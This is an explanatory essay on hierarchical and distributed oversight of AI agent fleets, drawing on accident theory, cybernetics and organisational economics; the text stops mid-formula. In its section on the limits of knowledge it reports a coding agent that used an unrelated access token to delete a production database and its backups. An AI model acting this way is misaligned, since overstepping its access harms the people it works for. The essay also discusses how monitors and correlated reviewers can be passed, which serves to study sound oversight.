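# Hierarchical and Distributed Oversight of Systems Their Overseers Cannot Fully Understand

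## Hierarchy, distribution and the limits of an overseer's knowledge

Oversight of a complex system means watching it, judging whether it is running as it should, and stepping in when it is not. The people who oversee nuclear plants, air traffic, financial markets and fleets of AI programs all know less about those systems than they would like. Organisations arrange oversight in two broad ways. Under hierarchical oversight, information flows up a chain of command and binding decisions flow down it. Under distributed oversight, several people or bodies can each watch, decide or intervene without permission from one centre. Sociologists, engineers and military researchers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about which arrangement works better for systems that nobody fully understands.

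Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own, using the company's software and accounts. The agents write code, answer customers and pay invoices. The company has one central safety office and twenty operating teams, each with about fifty agents. Nobody in the company can fully explain how the agents work. Who should watch them, who should decide what they may do, and who may stop them?

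Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, mentions that OpenAI had recently put about 10,000 agents on a single task. He thinks people can keep track of a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that beyond that adding more people does not help, so he wants large swarms outlawed. Distributed oversight rests on the opposite hope, that a hundred people with ten agents each can manage what one office cannot. Whether they can depends largely on whether each group of ten can go wrong by itself, or only together with the other ninety-nine groups.

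### Three gaps in an overseer's knowledge

A system is opaque to an overseer who cannot know how it works internally, what state it is in or what consequences its actions have. An overseer can lack any one of these kinds of knowledge without lacking the others, though people often treat the three as one problem.

The usual complaint about AI models is that people don't understand how they work internally. A language model computes its output using billions of numbers set during training. An engineer can read them all and still not learn why the model deleted a file instead of asking first.

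For a reactor's operators, not knowing its present state may be a more urgent problem than not understanding its internal workings. The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory of accidents on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes briefly. The instruments gave the operators correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of water, which made the situation worse. Over half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. Ignorance of internal workings also contributed, since the designers had never conceived that pockets of steam could make the readings misleading.

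In Perrow's market example, a large reinsurance company, which insures other insurers, found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than from insurance itself. It hired more traders, cut its property inspectors, and encouraged the remaining inspectors to accept overly risky buildings to bring in more premiums to trade with. Losses on the buildings rose, but the currency gains more than covered them, and the public bore the extra fires and explosions. The traders presumably understood currency trading and could look up their positions at any moment, but they had no reason to look for the effect of exchange rates on factory fires. Perrow neither names the company nor gives figures, so the case shows that such a gap in knowledge can exist, but not how common it is.

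AI agents can produce the same kind of surprise much faster. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent at the car-rental platform PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials while working in a staging environment, where engineers test changes. The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume, and the company lost its production database and the backups. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that even a complex system's developers often do not understand what a change to its code will do, so watching a model edit the code in real time gives no meaningful protection, although tests may.

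The gaps call for different remedies. A driver who cannot describe a gearbox can still drive safely with a speedometer and a fair idea of what the brakes will do. Manheim and Homewood use the speedometer as their example of a device that makes supervision possible. So the company may still be able to supervise its agents even though it cannot explain its model. With live logs, it would know more about what the agents are doing now. Tight limits on what they can reach would leave it fewer consequences to foresee.

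### Oversight and control

The phrase "human oversight" appears in much AI regulation, and Manheim and Homewood found that writers on both management and AI use it for two different activities, which they separate into control and oversight. Control takes place before or during operation, as part of running the system, and aims to prevent failures. They quote an older definition from the management literature, which describes control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and involves detecting failures, repairing the damage and giving people reasons to prevent the next one. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision". Hierarchical oversight and distributed oversight have that broad meaning, since they cover the power to intervene as well as monitoring.

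In the company, a software rule that no agent may pay out more than $500 is control, as is a team member halting an agent mid-task. Reading last week's logs is oversight, and so is the board's decision that someone must read them. The two activities depend on each other, because oversight meant to prevent a failure has to end in an act of control. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release, finds flaws that somebody then has to fix, and an alarm helps only if the person who hears it can switch something off.

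Whether an organisation can correct a system's errors afterwards or must prevent them in advance depends on how fast the system acts and whether its actions can be reversed. A bank can often catch a fraudulent payment after it has gone through and reverse it. A car's fuel-injection system works too fast for any person to intervene, so engineers have to build in the limits beforehand. Manheim and Homewood warn that even a person whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made may provide only the appearance of oversight.

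Whether an activity counts as oversight or control also depends on where management draws the boundary of the system. On an automated production line, a human inspector who rejects bad parts is overseeing the system if it consists only of the machine, but is part of the control mechanism if the system includes the inspector. Likewise, the twenty teams are a control on the agents, but the board needs oversight of the teams and agents together, so somebody has to check whether the teams ever use their power to stop.

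### What an organisation can centralise or spread

An organisation can hold at least five things at the centre or spread them out, and it can choose separately for each.

| | Held at the centre | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Only the safety office sees all the agents' logs | Every team sees every team's logs |
| Decisions | The office approves each new task | Each team sets its own agents' tasks |
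| Stop authority (the right to halt an operation without first asking a superior) | Only the office may halt an agent | Any team member may halt any agent |
| Standards | The office writes one rulebook | Each team writes its own |
| Accountability | The head of the office answers for every failure | Each team answers for its own agents |

Even with only these two settings per row, the company has thirty-two possible arrangements. One is wholly central, one is wholly distributed, and the other thirty are mixtures.

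*Distributed Decision Making* (National Academies, 1990), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gave a similar list long before AI agents existed. It notes that people disagreed about what the term in its title meant, and suggests asking what exactly an organisation distributes. Its candidates include the information behind plans, responsibility for choices, accountability for them, the chance to receive feedback, and the ability to change course or override a plan. An organisation may spread these over time and space as well as over people and units. The workshop took up the question because new technology had sharpened the tension between controlling people and letting them respond to their own situations. The report says that a fleet facing high-speed missiles, or a multinational company facing round-the-clock trading, had lost the "opportunities for internal consultation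 and coordination" that a slower age allowed.

NATO researchers later turned three such scales into a graph, the "approach space" for command and control. As Alberts, Bernier and colleagues (2013) describe it in *C2 Approaches*, its axes are the allocation of decision rights, who interacts with whom, and the distribution of information. In one set of experiments, they measured decision rights as the proportion of people who exercised any, and information as the average percentage of the available facts that each person received. The traditional military hierarchy occupies one corner of the space, and the opposite corner is occupied by what they call the edge organisation, whose members are closely networked and share both facts and decisions. The axes can vary separately. In simulated runs with the same type of command, more information reached people when they could send facts directly to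 one another as well as post them on a website. However, Alberts and colleagues cite a school of military writers who hold that all three need to change in balance.

American aviation has separated the collection of safety reports from the power to punish. Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, relates that in the late 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator, sponsored a supposedly non-punitive scheme for reporting dangerous incidents, but pilots and controllers did not support it. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia after a confusing map and a misread message from air traffic control. United Airlines' own reporting scheme had already warned its pilots of that hazard. The regulator tried again, this time letting the space agency NASA supervise. NASA brought in an outside contractor, and people who reported got immunity except in extreme cases.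 The new scheme opened in 1975 and drew over 4,000 reports a year. It worked because the central body that gathered the reports did not hold the power to punish.

An organisation can also set standards centrally and leave others to apply them. Fischhoff and Johnson, in *The Possibility of Distributed Decision Making*, recommend roughly this, advising leaders who cannot understand their subordinates' world to tell them what to do but not how to do it. The safety office might rule that no agent touches a production database without a second person's approval. The teams would apply the rule, any team member could halt an agent that broke it, and cases the rule did not cover would go up to the office (escalation).

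Fischhoff and Johnson see drawbacks in both distributed and central arrangements. Units that talk mainly to one another may solve their local problems and leave the whole unstable. A central node can build a common picture, but only with extraordinary attention to who believes what. They also warn of "intellectual common-mode failures", in which people with the same background share the same misconception and grow more confident because they agree. If the safety office trains all twenty teams from one manual, all twenty may miss the same thing. Engineers call the general problem common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent safeguards fail together for one shared reason. Vagueness about who may do what is another danger. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), divided responsibility works as a check only if roles and powers of intervention are clear.

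### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The demands on a mixture of hierarchical and distributed oversight depend on the system being overseen, which is still usually described in Perrow's two terms. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between parts, so a disturbance in one quickly reaches others and leaves little time to respond. When several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, Perrow calls the result a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he means that such accidents are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

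One of his cases involves an unplanned interaction. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was going up the Mississippi when it scraped a sunken wreck that some charts had in the wrong place. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Though no designer had connected the tank to the engine room, they were close enough for this to happen.

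Proximity heads Perrow's list of the features of complex systems. The others are:

- common-mode connections, where one component serves several others
- interconnected subsystems
- limited substitutions
- feedback loops
- multiple and interacting controls
- indirect information
- limited understanding

Several of these directly make a system harder to understand. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, points out that feedback controls, for instance, can hide the cause of an abnormal state because they are meant to keep everything looking stable. Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, which follow an expected sequence or are at least plain to see. A complicated process can still be linear in this sense, and he counts the manufacture of F-16 fighters as an example. He stresses that systems differ only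 in degree, since linear interactions predominate in all of them.

A tightly coupled system has its own list of features:

- processes that cannot wait
- steps in a fixed order
- only one method of reaching the goal
- little slack in supplies, equipment or staff
- buffers and backups that exist only if designers put them there
- substitutes that are likewise few and planned in advance

People running a loosely coupled system can often improvise a repair from whatever is at hand.

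Perrow's chart sets the two properties against each other.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

Perrow argued that systems such as nuclear plants need central and local control at once, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and a failure in one part cannot be isolated from the rest. When part of a dam fails, the failure cannot be isolated either, but everyone can understand what has happened. Faults at different points on an assembly line do not combine in surprising ways. A university is full of unexpected interactions and even values them, but it can replace an absent dean and retract or delay a mistaken decision.

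*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that applying Perrow to an AI deployment requires an account of its actual interactions, and where the 1,000 agents belong depends on those interactions. If each agent drafts replies to separate customers and a person sends them, the company is close to the assembly line. If the same agents pass work to one another, share credentials and write to one live database, the company has moved towards the reactor without any change to the model. The PocketOS token was an unplanned connection of this type. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a related hazard called strong coupling, in which agents that are too close and too similar build on one another's actions even when those actions do harm, and errors spread faster as a result. Organisations can also loosen coupling, as air traffic control did once separation rules and narrow routes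 were technically feasible.

Critics have found the two terms hard to define. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, calls the theory's concepts ill-defined, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, so the axes of the chart are not fully independent. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried to make the concepts measurable. He drew a computer system's requirements as a graph and computed fifteen numbers from it, such as how many independent paths run through it. Then 32 people each used a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting controller. They rated the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the fifteen numbers tracked those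 ratings. This is decent support for the idea that interactive complexity causes opacity, though it comes from questionnaires about a lighting system, not from accidents. No formula yet gives a fleet's position on Perrow's chart, so the company would have to judge its own.

Evidence on how to oversee such systems comes from many sources. Mathematicians and economists have proved results about controllers and organisations, which hold wherever their assumptions do. Accident investigators have reconstructed failures in great detail, but Perrow complains that they blame the conditions they find afterwards, while nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Field researchers, by contrast, have studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology at high tempo with very few serious failures. Other evidence comes from military and nuclear archives,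 statistical comparisons of workplaces, and laboratory experiments with human teams and, lately, with teams of AI agents. Records from automated systems already in use show what happens when they act faster than their supervisors, and regulators have years of practice in dividing oversight between governments, developers and outsiders.

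## Theory: how much a controller has to know

### Counting disturbances and responses

In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published his law of requisite variety. Variety means the number of different states something can take. According to the law, a controller with few responses can narrow the range of outcomes only a little. In a 1958 article, reprinted as *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (Ashby, 1991), he applied the law to the control of complex systems.

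Ashby treated control as a kind of game. A disturbance arrives, the controller sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Here is a table with four disturbances, two responses and four possible outcomes, *a* to *d*.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | *a* | *b* |
| Disturbance 2 | *b* | *a* |
| Disturbance 3 | *c* | *d* |
| Disturbance 4 | *d* | *c* |

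Under either response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so the controller can give at most two disturbances the same outcome, one under each response. By choosing well, it can turn disturbances 1 and 2 into *a*, and 3 and 4 into *c*, but it cannot give all four the same outcome.

The same counting works for 64 disturbances and eight responses. If no outcome appears twice in a column, any one outcome can absorb at most eight disturbances, one for each response. So at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 different outcomes remain, however cleverly the controller chooses. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

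log₂(outcomes) ≥ log₂(disturbances) − log₂(responses)

Here 6 bits minus 3 bits leaves 3 bits, or eight outcomes. To hold everything to one outcome, the controller would need 64 responses.

Suppose the safety office of the company with 1,000 AI agents faces 64 kinds of trouble and has eight standing orders, such as halting an agent or revoking its credentials. If the table has this form and only one outcome is safe, the office can reach that outcome for at most eight kinds of trouble. To cover more, it could write more orders, accept more outcomes as safe, or prevent some of the trouble by taking tools away from the agents. Better reports may also help. If the reports sort the 64 kinds of trouble into only four categories, the office can use at most four of its eight orders, and at least sixteen outcomes remain.

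*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the law to AI and distinguishes what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). Only effective variety counts towards control. An office with a halt button for every agent has plenty of intrinsic variety, but if its staff never press the buttons, its effective variety is close to zero.

The law limits the capacity for control but not where that capacity sits, so it doesn't rule out central control of a large fleet. If each of the company's twenty teams has eight responses to its own 64 kinds of trouble, the teams together have 60 bits of response against 120 bits of disturbance. A central office with twenty desks, one for each team, would have the same 60 bits and the same shortfall. If the office could only send one order to everybody at once, it would have 3 bits. Separate teams can struggle with trouble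 that shows up only across teams. If agents from two teams use the same credential, for example, neither team may see enough to pick the right response.

The calculation also holds only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. Many safety measures work because they break this condition. If halting an agent before it acts always ends in "nothing happened", that one response deals with every disturbance. If an outcome can appear up to four times in a column, each outcome can cover 32 disturbances instead of eight, and the minimum falls from eight outcomes to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web article on cybernetics, objects to the slogan "only variety can destroy variety" on similar grounds, because buffering, the passive damping of disturbances, reduces variety without any matching response. Its example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow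 down its random movements, yet normally finds food and avoids poison in a quite complex environment.

### Whether a regulator must contain a model

A controller with enough responses still has to pick the right one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that this requires a model of the system, so model-making goes "from optional to compulsory". People often cite the title as though it were the theorem, but Conant and Ashby proved a much narrower result.

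In their set-up, the system is in some state, such as the positions of the aircraft around an airport, and the regulator, such as the control tower, takes some action. State and action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of scatter:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, two outcomes with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 have about 0.81 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

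The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution more lopsided and lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state. If several actions produce that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, which is why Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators may do just as well without following such a rule, but they regard those as "unnecessarily complex".

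John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the theorem's original paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Under the theorem's definition, a regulator that copied the system's state as its output would count as a model of the system. So would one that took the same action in every state, provided that this was optimal. He also points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly. This assumes away the problem facing overseers of opaque systems, who cannot see the state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likewise describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

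Low entropy is also an odd definition of success. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* discusses a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which is far too hot to live in. The thermostat still counts as a "good" regulator because the temperature hardly varies.

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. He first lets the regulator see only some data about the system, and has it maximise expected utility, the average value of the results, instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then chooses as if it had worked out the probability of each possible state from the data and used only those probabilities. It need not actually calculate them. Wentworth was unsure whether this also holds when the regulator minimises entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for an entropy-minimising regulator with imperfect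 knowledge.

In the other step he looks for conditions under which a regulator really must store a model. Imagine that the safety office's night shift reads the logs and leaves a note for the day shift, which cannot see the logs itself. In the morning a manager asks the day shift to make a decision. If the only possible question is whether to halt the agents, the note can be one word. If the manager might ask anything at all, the note has to preserve everything the logs revealed about the system's state. Wentworth proves that the shortest sufficient note is then equivalent to the full set of probabilities. His conditions are that:

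- the regulator decides optimally
- information arrives in stages, so some of it has to be kept
- storing information is costly
- later information can pose so many different problems that any difference in the probabilities would change the best decision in at least one of them

An overseer with one narrow job does not meet the last condition.

Some related engineering results show that a designer can build a regulator with an internal model, but not that a regulator must have one. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) cites such results for feedback regulators of nonlinear systems, under several technical assumptions. These results give a reason to try building a model but leave open whether a simpler device would work. Even a useful model can go out of date. Conant and Ashby note that if the system's statistics change, the regulator's model has to change with them. An office that had learned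 how one language model behaves might therefore have to start again after an upgrade.

### Staying within safe limits

Most overseers want to keep the system out of trouble, not find the best possible action at every moment. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this more modest aim in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They begin with a "good set" of acceptable states, such as all those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. A controller is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of states that the controller and its environment never leave once they are in it.

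Virgo and colleagues then show that an observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its environment. For each internal state of the controller, the observer lists the environmental states that can accompany it within the safe collection. After every action and sensor reading, the environment's new state is on the list for the controller's new state, so the lists stay consistent with the evidence, as a careful reasoner's beliefs would. Every good regulator therefore "has a model", but in a sense that depends on the observer, and the model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its list never changes, while a detective who eliminates suspects one by one has a model that changes with every clue.

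A simple thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Its heater is either on or off, and neither setting shows whether the room is cooling because of a snowstorm or an open window. Conant and Ashby call this kind of control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it responds only after the temperature has started to go wrong. They prefer control that responds to the cause. If icy air blows past a cow, for example, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its blood temperature rises without falling first. But a small initial drop does no harm if an overseer only needs to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. The thermostat fails if the room cools faster than the heater can warm it.

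A circuit breaker works with even less knowledge. It cuts the power when the current goes above a set level, and nobody needs to know why the current rose. But an engineer had to know how much current the wires could carry to choose that level, so the breaker still depends on a model used at the design stage. An ordinary breaker also protects only against currents too large for the wires. It will not trip for a smaller current that can still kill a person, and cutting the power is itself dangerous if a patient's ventilator is on the circuit.

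A $500 limit on each payment an agent makes resembles a circuit breaker. The company can enforce it without understanding why the agent wants to pay, and it would work well against single large mistakes, though not against a thousand payments of $499. It is harder to stop an agent without understanding what it is doing, because an agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished. Similarly, a nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so its operators need cooling as well as an off switch. An overseer without a full model of the system needs a warning that comes early enough and a response that is safe whatever caused the warning. Finding out whether a system offers both may take a lot of knowledge, but people can gather it in advance, and not all of them have to be on duty when the warning comes.

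### Knowledge on the spot

The best-known argument for leaving decisions to people lower down comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objects to central planning because no single mind ever has all the facts a plan needs. These facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. His examples of such people include a shipper who makes a living from the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities. A central board could collect statistics, but statistics combine items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Hayek concludes that the board has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

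In the company, a team that handles invoices knows that one supplier always bills twice in December. The safety office, unaware of this, would see duplicate payments and might halt the agent unnecessarily. Sending the office every such fact would take more time than most of the decisions justify, and many of the facts would be out of date by the time they arrived.

But Hayek distinguishes knowledge of particular circumstances from scientific knowledge of general rules, and concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to hold the latter. Explaining why a language model misreads a certain kind of instruction requires scientific knowledge. The invoice team has no advantage in finding that explanation, and combining twenty equally puzzled teams would not produce one. On his argument, then, the company should let the team judge whether a payment looks odd, and have people who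 study the model across all the teams investigate why the agent made it.

Local staff can also be wrong about their own surroundings, since being nearby helps only if the local signs are informative. The operators at Three Mile Island were on site, but their instruments misled them.

Hayek thought people could act well in a system without understanding all of it. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price rises and they use less. He adds that people constantly rely on rules and symbols "whose meaning we do not understand". This is encouraging for an overseer of an opaque system, but it depends on two things the company may lack. The practices he has in mind grew out of habits that had already proved successful, whereas the agents are new. The person on the spot also needs a signal from outside. Prices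 provide one in a market, but no price rises when an agent in one team acquires a credential that could damage another team's database. Even where prices exist, they can leave out the danger, as they did for the reinsurance company whose currency profits came with extra factory fires.

Hayek was also writing about a setting in which individual mistakes are tolerable. Some tin users will cut back too much and others too little, and he is content that they generally "move in the right direction". An overseer cannot rely on a system's actions being right on average when one wrong action can delete the company's records.

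### Formal and real authority

Even if the company keeps the right to decide at the centre, the centre may not keep control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A superior can have formal authority while a subordinate has real authority.

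In their model, a subordinate looks for a project and a superior may investigate too. Neither knows at first which projects are good, and some are bad enough that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than choose at random. The superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and both probabilities rise with effort. The superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α measures how well their interests agree. If the superior holds formal authority, the superior's expected payoff is:

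E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of the superior's effort

The second term represents rubber-stamping. When only the subordinate is informed, the superior does best by approving whatever the subordinate proposes, because refusing would bring nothing and choosing alone would be worse. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the safety office would choose for itself in 20% of cases and approve a team's proposal without understanding it in 64%. In the remaining 16%, nobody would know enough to act. Even a fully alert, hard-working office would do the same, so this problem is separate from approval fatigue, in which reviewers stop reading what they approve.

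If the team holds formal authority, the office's payoff becomes:

e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B − the cost of the superior's effort

If B = 100 and α = 0.8, then before subtracting the cost of effort, central authority is worth 71.2 to the office and delegation 68. The right to overrule is worth only 3.2 because it matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. The possibility of being overruled also discourages the team from learning. If delegation raised the team's chance of being informed to 0.9, and the office's own chance fell to 0.1 because it had less reason to investigate, delegation would be worth 73 and the office would do better by giving up its right to decide. The numbers are invented, but the directions of change follow from the model.

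Central authority can also reduce the information that reaches the superior. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's will withhold facts that would help the superior investigate, because a better-informed superior is more likely to interfere. Subordinates gain real authority when the superior supervises many of them, and also when a decision is urgent, because the superior then has time for only a cursory check. The safety office has both problems, because it supervises twenty teams and the agents may finish a task in minutes.

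The case for the rubber stamp assumes that a typical proposal from below does the superior some good. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm the superior. If the subordinate can supply evidence that the superior can check, an uninformed superior regains some power by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project. The safety office could do this by demanding a test showing that an agent cannot reach the production database. The office would need to understand the test but not the agent. This method fails if the team doesn't understand the agent well enough to produce such a test.

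They also describe a compromise in which the subordinate may start a project without permission and the superior evaluates it later, stopping it only if the losses are large enough to justify intervening. This preserves more of the subordinate's initiative than prior approval does. It suits reversible work, so it might be suitable for drafts of customer emails but not for deletions.

Aghion and Tirole offer mostly anecdotal evidence and admit that real authority is hard to measure. One possible measure is how often superiors overrule subordinates, but subordinates may not propose things they expect to be rejected. A superior who never overrules anyone may therefore have no real authority, or so much that nobody makes such proposals.

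### Sending rare problems upward

Aghion and Tirole's superior is often less informed than the subordinate. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, starts from the opposite case. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists who can solve harder ones, so nobody has to learn everything. Garicano shows that this hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is hard to match a problem with somebody who can solve it.

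It can be efficient for teams to pass a specialist only the problems they can't solve. Suppose a specialist can hear sixteen problems a day. If the teams solve 90% of their problems themselves, one specialist can serve teams that run into 160 problems a day. If the teams learn enough to solve 95%, the same specialist can cover 320. More knowledgeable teams therefore make the specialist more useful, and the company can have both strong teams and a strong centre.

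The evidence for such hierarchies is fairly good in ordinary businesses. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* used confidential data on thousands of American law offices from the 1992 Census of Services and found support for a central proposition of its model, which rests on making fuller use of knowledge once someone has acquired it. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* surveys the still young empirical literature and reports that it has so far confirmed many of the theory's more salient implications. An experienced law partner usually knows more about a hard case than a new associate, but seniority is a poor guide to who can explain a system that behaves in ways nobody has seen before.

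If nobody higher up knows more, escalating a problem takes up the specialist's time and the problem comes back unsolved. It may also come back with an approval, which makes the decision look better informed than it was. The person who can help may be on another team, and if a searchable record of past incidents makes that person easy to find, there is less reason to send the problem upward first.

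Escalation can still be worthwhile when the central office understands no single incident better than the teams do. The office may notice that several teams reported the same thing at about the same time, and it may be able to pay for an investigation or halt agents in several teams together. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the two sides do nothing when both are ignorant, and doing nothing does no harm. But when agents are already running, doing nothing lets them carry on. An escalation rule therefore has to specify what happens to the agents while nobody has an answer. For instance, they could lose permission to change any data until somebody does.

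## Theory: how approvals, vetoes and coordination are best arranged

### One approval or two

A reviewer can err by blocking a good action or by approving a bad one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how different arrangements of reviewers trade one error against the other. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, and each level reviews only what the level below has approved. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another. In a committee, everyone reviews every project, and a project goes ahead if a minimum number approve.

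Suppose each reviewer at the company with 1,000 AI agents approves 90% of good actions and 30% of bad ones, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Good actions passed | Bad actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| Both of two must approve | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| Either of two may approve | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% |
| Two of three must approve | 97.2% | 21.6% |

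If each of n reviewers passes an action with probability p, a hierarchy passes it with probability pⁿ and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The better rule depends on how many of the actions are bad and how much harm they do. Requiring approval from "either" instead of "both" lets through another 18% of the good actions and another 42% of the bad ones. If 99 in 100 proposed actions are good, the change is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad action is less than about 42 times the benefit of a good one. That might be true of drafts of customer emails, but not of deletions from a production database. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that as the mix of projects improves, a polyarchy performs better relative to a committee, and a committee relative to a hierarchy. As the mix gets worse, a committee should require more approvals.

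Requiring two approvals out of three beats a single reviewer on both counts, and bigger committees do better still. With enough independent reviewers, the company could avoid nearly all mistakes by requiring, say, 60% of them to approve. But reviews cost money, which is why Sah and Stiglitz put the cost of evaluation at the centre of their analysis. In a two-level hierarchy, a good action needs 1.9 reviews on average, since the upper level sees only the 90% that the lower level passed. In a two-person polyarchy, it needs only 1.1. If most of the agents' actions are good, requiring two approvals therefore nearly doubles the cost of reviewing, while accepting either reviewer's approval adds little. A committee of two always needs two reviews, but its members can work at the same time, so it is the quickest of the three arrangements, and the hierarchy is the slowest.

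Sah and Stiglitz treat each reviewer's error rates as fixed. They acknowledge that the rates may depend on the organisation, but leave this out of the main analysis. This dependence could matter a lot in practice, because a reviewer who knows a colleague will also check an action may check it less carefully.

### The right to stop

If any team member may halt any agent, an action goes through only when nobody objects, which is the same as requiring everyone's consent. This stop authority spreads power widely, but it passes and blocks the same actions as one of Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies. A company that distributes its oversight therefore has to decide whether to give more people the right to start actions, which makes it more permissive, or the right to stop them, which makes it more cautious.

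Giving more people a veto stops more bad actions, but also more good ones. If any one of ten people can stop an action, and each wrongly stops 2% of good actions independently of the others, about 82% of good actions get through (0.98¹⁰). With fifty people, only 36% would. However, the ten don't need to be very perceptive. Even if each independently notices only a fifth of the bad actions, together they let through just 11%.

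Letting anyone stop an action is equivalent to requiring everyone's consent only if everyone reviews every action. Under stop authority, an action that nobody reads goes ahead, whereas an approval rule would hold it until somebody had read it. Suppose each of the ten people reviews a random tenth of the actions, stopping 70% of the bad ones they see and wrongly stopping 2% of the good ones. Then 98% of good actions go ahead, but so do 48% of bad ones.

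A wrong stop also does little harm if the work can resume at once. Aircraft carriers can give junior sailors the right to stop a landing partly because the pilot can usually go round and try again. The company could do the same for any task that an agent can pause and resume without damage.

### Reviewers who share their mistakes

Two reviewers are much less useful when they tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that in half of all cases both simply follow the same risk score and reach one shared verdict, and in the other half they judge separately. Bad actions then pass in

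0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9% = 19.5%

of cases, more than twice the 9% that independent reviewers would allow.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind would hardly help. Ten independent reviewers who all had to approve would pass about six bad actions in a million. If the ten share one verdict half the time, they pass at least 15% of bad actions, because in those cases they act as a single reviewer who passes 30%. Adding a hundred more would leave the rate at 15%. To lower it, the company would have to improve the risk score or stop some reviewers from relying on that score.

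Shared training, data and tools can all produce this kind of common-cause failure. If a deletion is missing from the agents' log, every reviewer who works from the log will miss it, however conscientious they are. And if an agent happens on wording that passes one team's checking software, the same wording will pass for every team that uses that software.

The problem is easy to measure when the reviewers are themselves language models, because researchers can give them all the same questions. A common formula converts n judges into a number of "effective votes", roughly the number of independent judges who would supply as much evidence:

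effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

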